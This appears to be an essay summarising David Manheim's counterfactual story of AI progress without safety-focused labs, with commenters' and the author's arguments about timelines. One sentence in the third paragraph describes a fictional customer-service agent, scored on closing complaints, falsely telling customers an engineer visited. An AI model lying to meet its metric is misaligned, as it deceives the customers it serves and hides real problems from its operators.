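In 2025 David Manheim, who works on large-scale risks from technology, wrote a story about a world where nobody took AGI seriously. In the story, DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic don't exist, and Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell never start to worry. Google Brain, Microsoft and a few Chinese labs do most of the research, and investment grows far more slowly.

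In one counterfactual scenario, cloud companies begin selling raw language models, somewhat better than GPT-2, as a dull business service in 2021. Nobody pays for human feedback, and customers must handle the models' bad behaviour themselves. Researchers inside the big firms release small models under permissive licences to please developers, which sounds a lot like FAIR. Hobbyists are the first to notice that far more training text makes a model much better. The big firms quietly adopt the idea and reach the level of GPT-3.5 in 2025 and the size of GPT-4 in 2026, for a few million dollars instead of a hundred million or more. In 2027 they spend billions and build models at the level of "GPT-6".

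On these dates, Manheim's world is about three years behind the real one at GPT-4 but only about a year behind at GPT-6, if his guess at what that name would mean was roughly right. By 2028 it has mostly caught up with *AI 2027*, a 2025 forecast in which AI takes over AI research within a few years. Accidents happen along the way. For example, one company's customer-service agent, which is scored on closing complaints, tells customers that an engineer has already visited. Companies respond with more monitoring and carry on. Manheim concluded that without the worried labs, AI ability would have risen later and faster, with much less attention to safety, though he also said that a story isn't evidence.

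One commenter expected a world without Eliezer Yudkowsky or Nick Bostrom to be only six months to a year behind ours in AI by 2025. Philosophy students already discussed thinking machines, a computer had beaten the world chess champion, and writers such as Ray Kurzweil were predicting when computers would overtake people. In the commenter's view, Yudkowsky introduced founders to investors who would have found similar projects a little later without him. Manheim replied that people wrongly treat technology as predetermined, noting that solar power had languished for a couple of decades. He doubted that Microsoft and Facebook would have focused on LLMs if they had led the field.

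Another commenter thought that companion chatbots such as Replika would have led to large language models, because users would want help with essays and homework, and the company would have to build bigger models to provide it. Manheim answered that Replika's original design didn't scale well and that the company had soon switched to a model based on OpenAI's GPT-2. The commenter had also imagined that harm to users would make people ask about chatbots' values, but decided this was implausible because so little had been done about Meta's chatbots.

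Manheim raises a good question about Facebook, and FAIR's slowness after GPT-3 supports his doubt. But he seems to underestimate how quickly companies would have built large models. By February 2020, Nvidia, Google and Microsoft had trained models with 8.3, 11 and 17 billion parameters, between five and eleven times as many as GPT-2, although Nvidia had based its model on GPT-2. FAIR's BlenderBot, of similar size, followed in April. Facebook was already building larger chatbots for its own reasons, so his doubt is a much stronger argument against Facebook building a model like GPT-3 in 2020 than in 2024.
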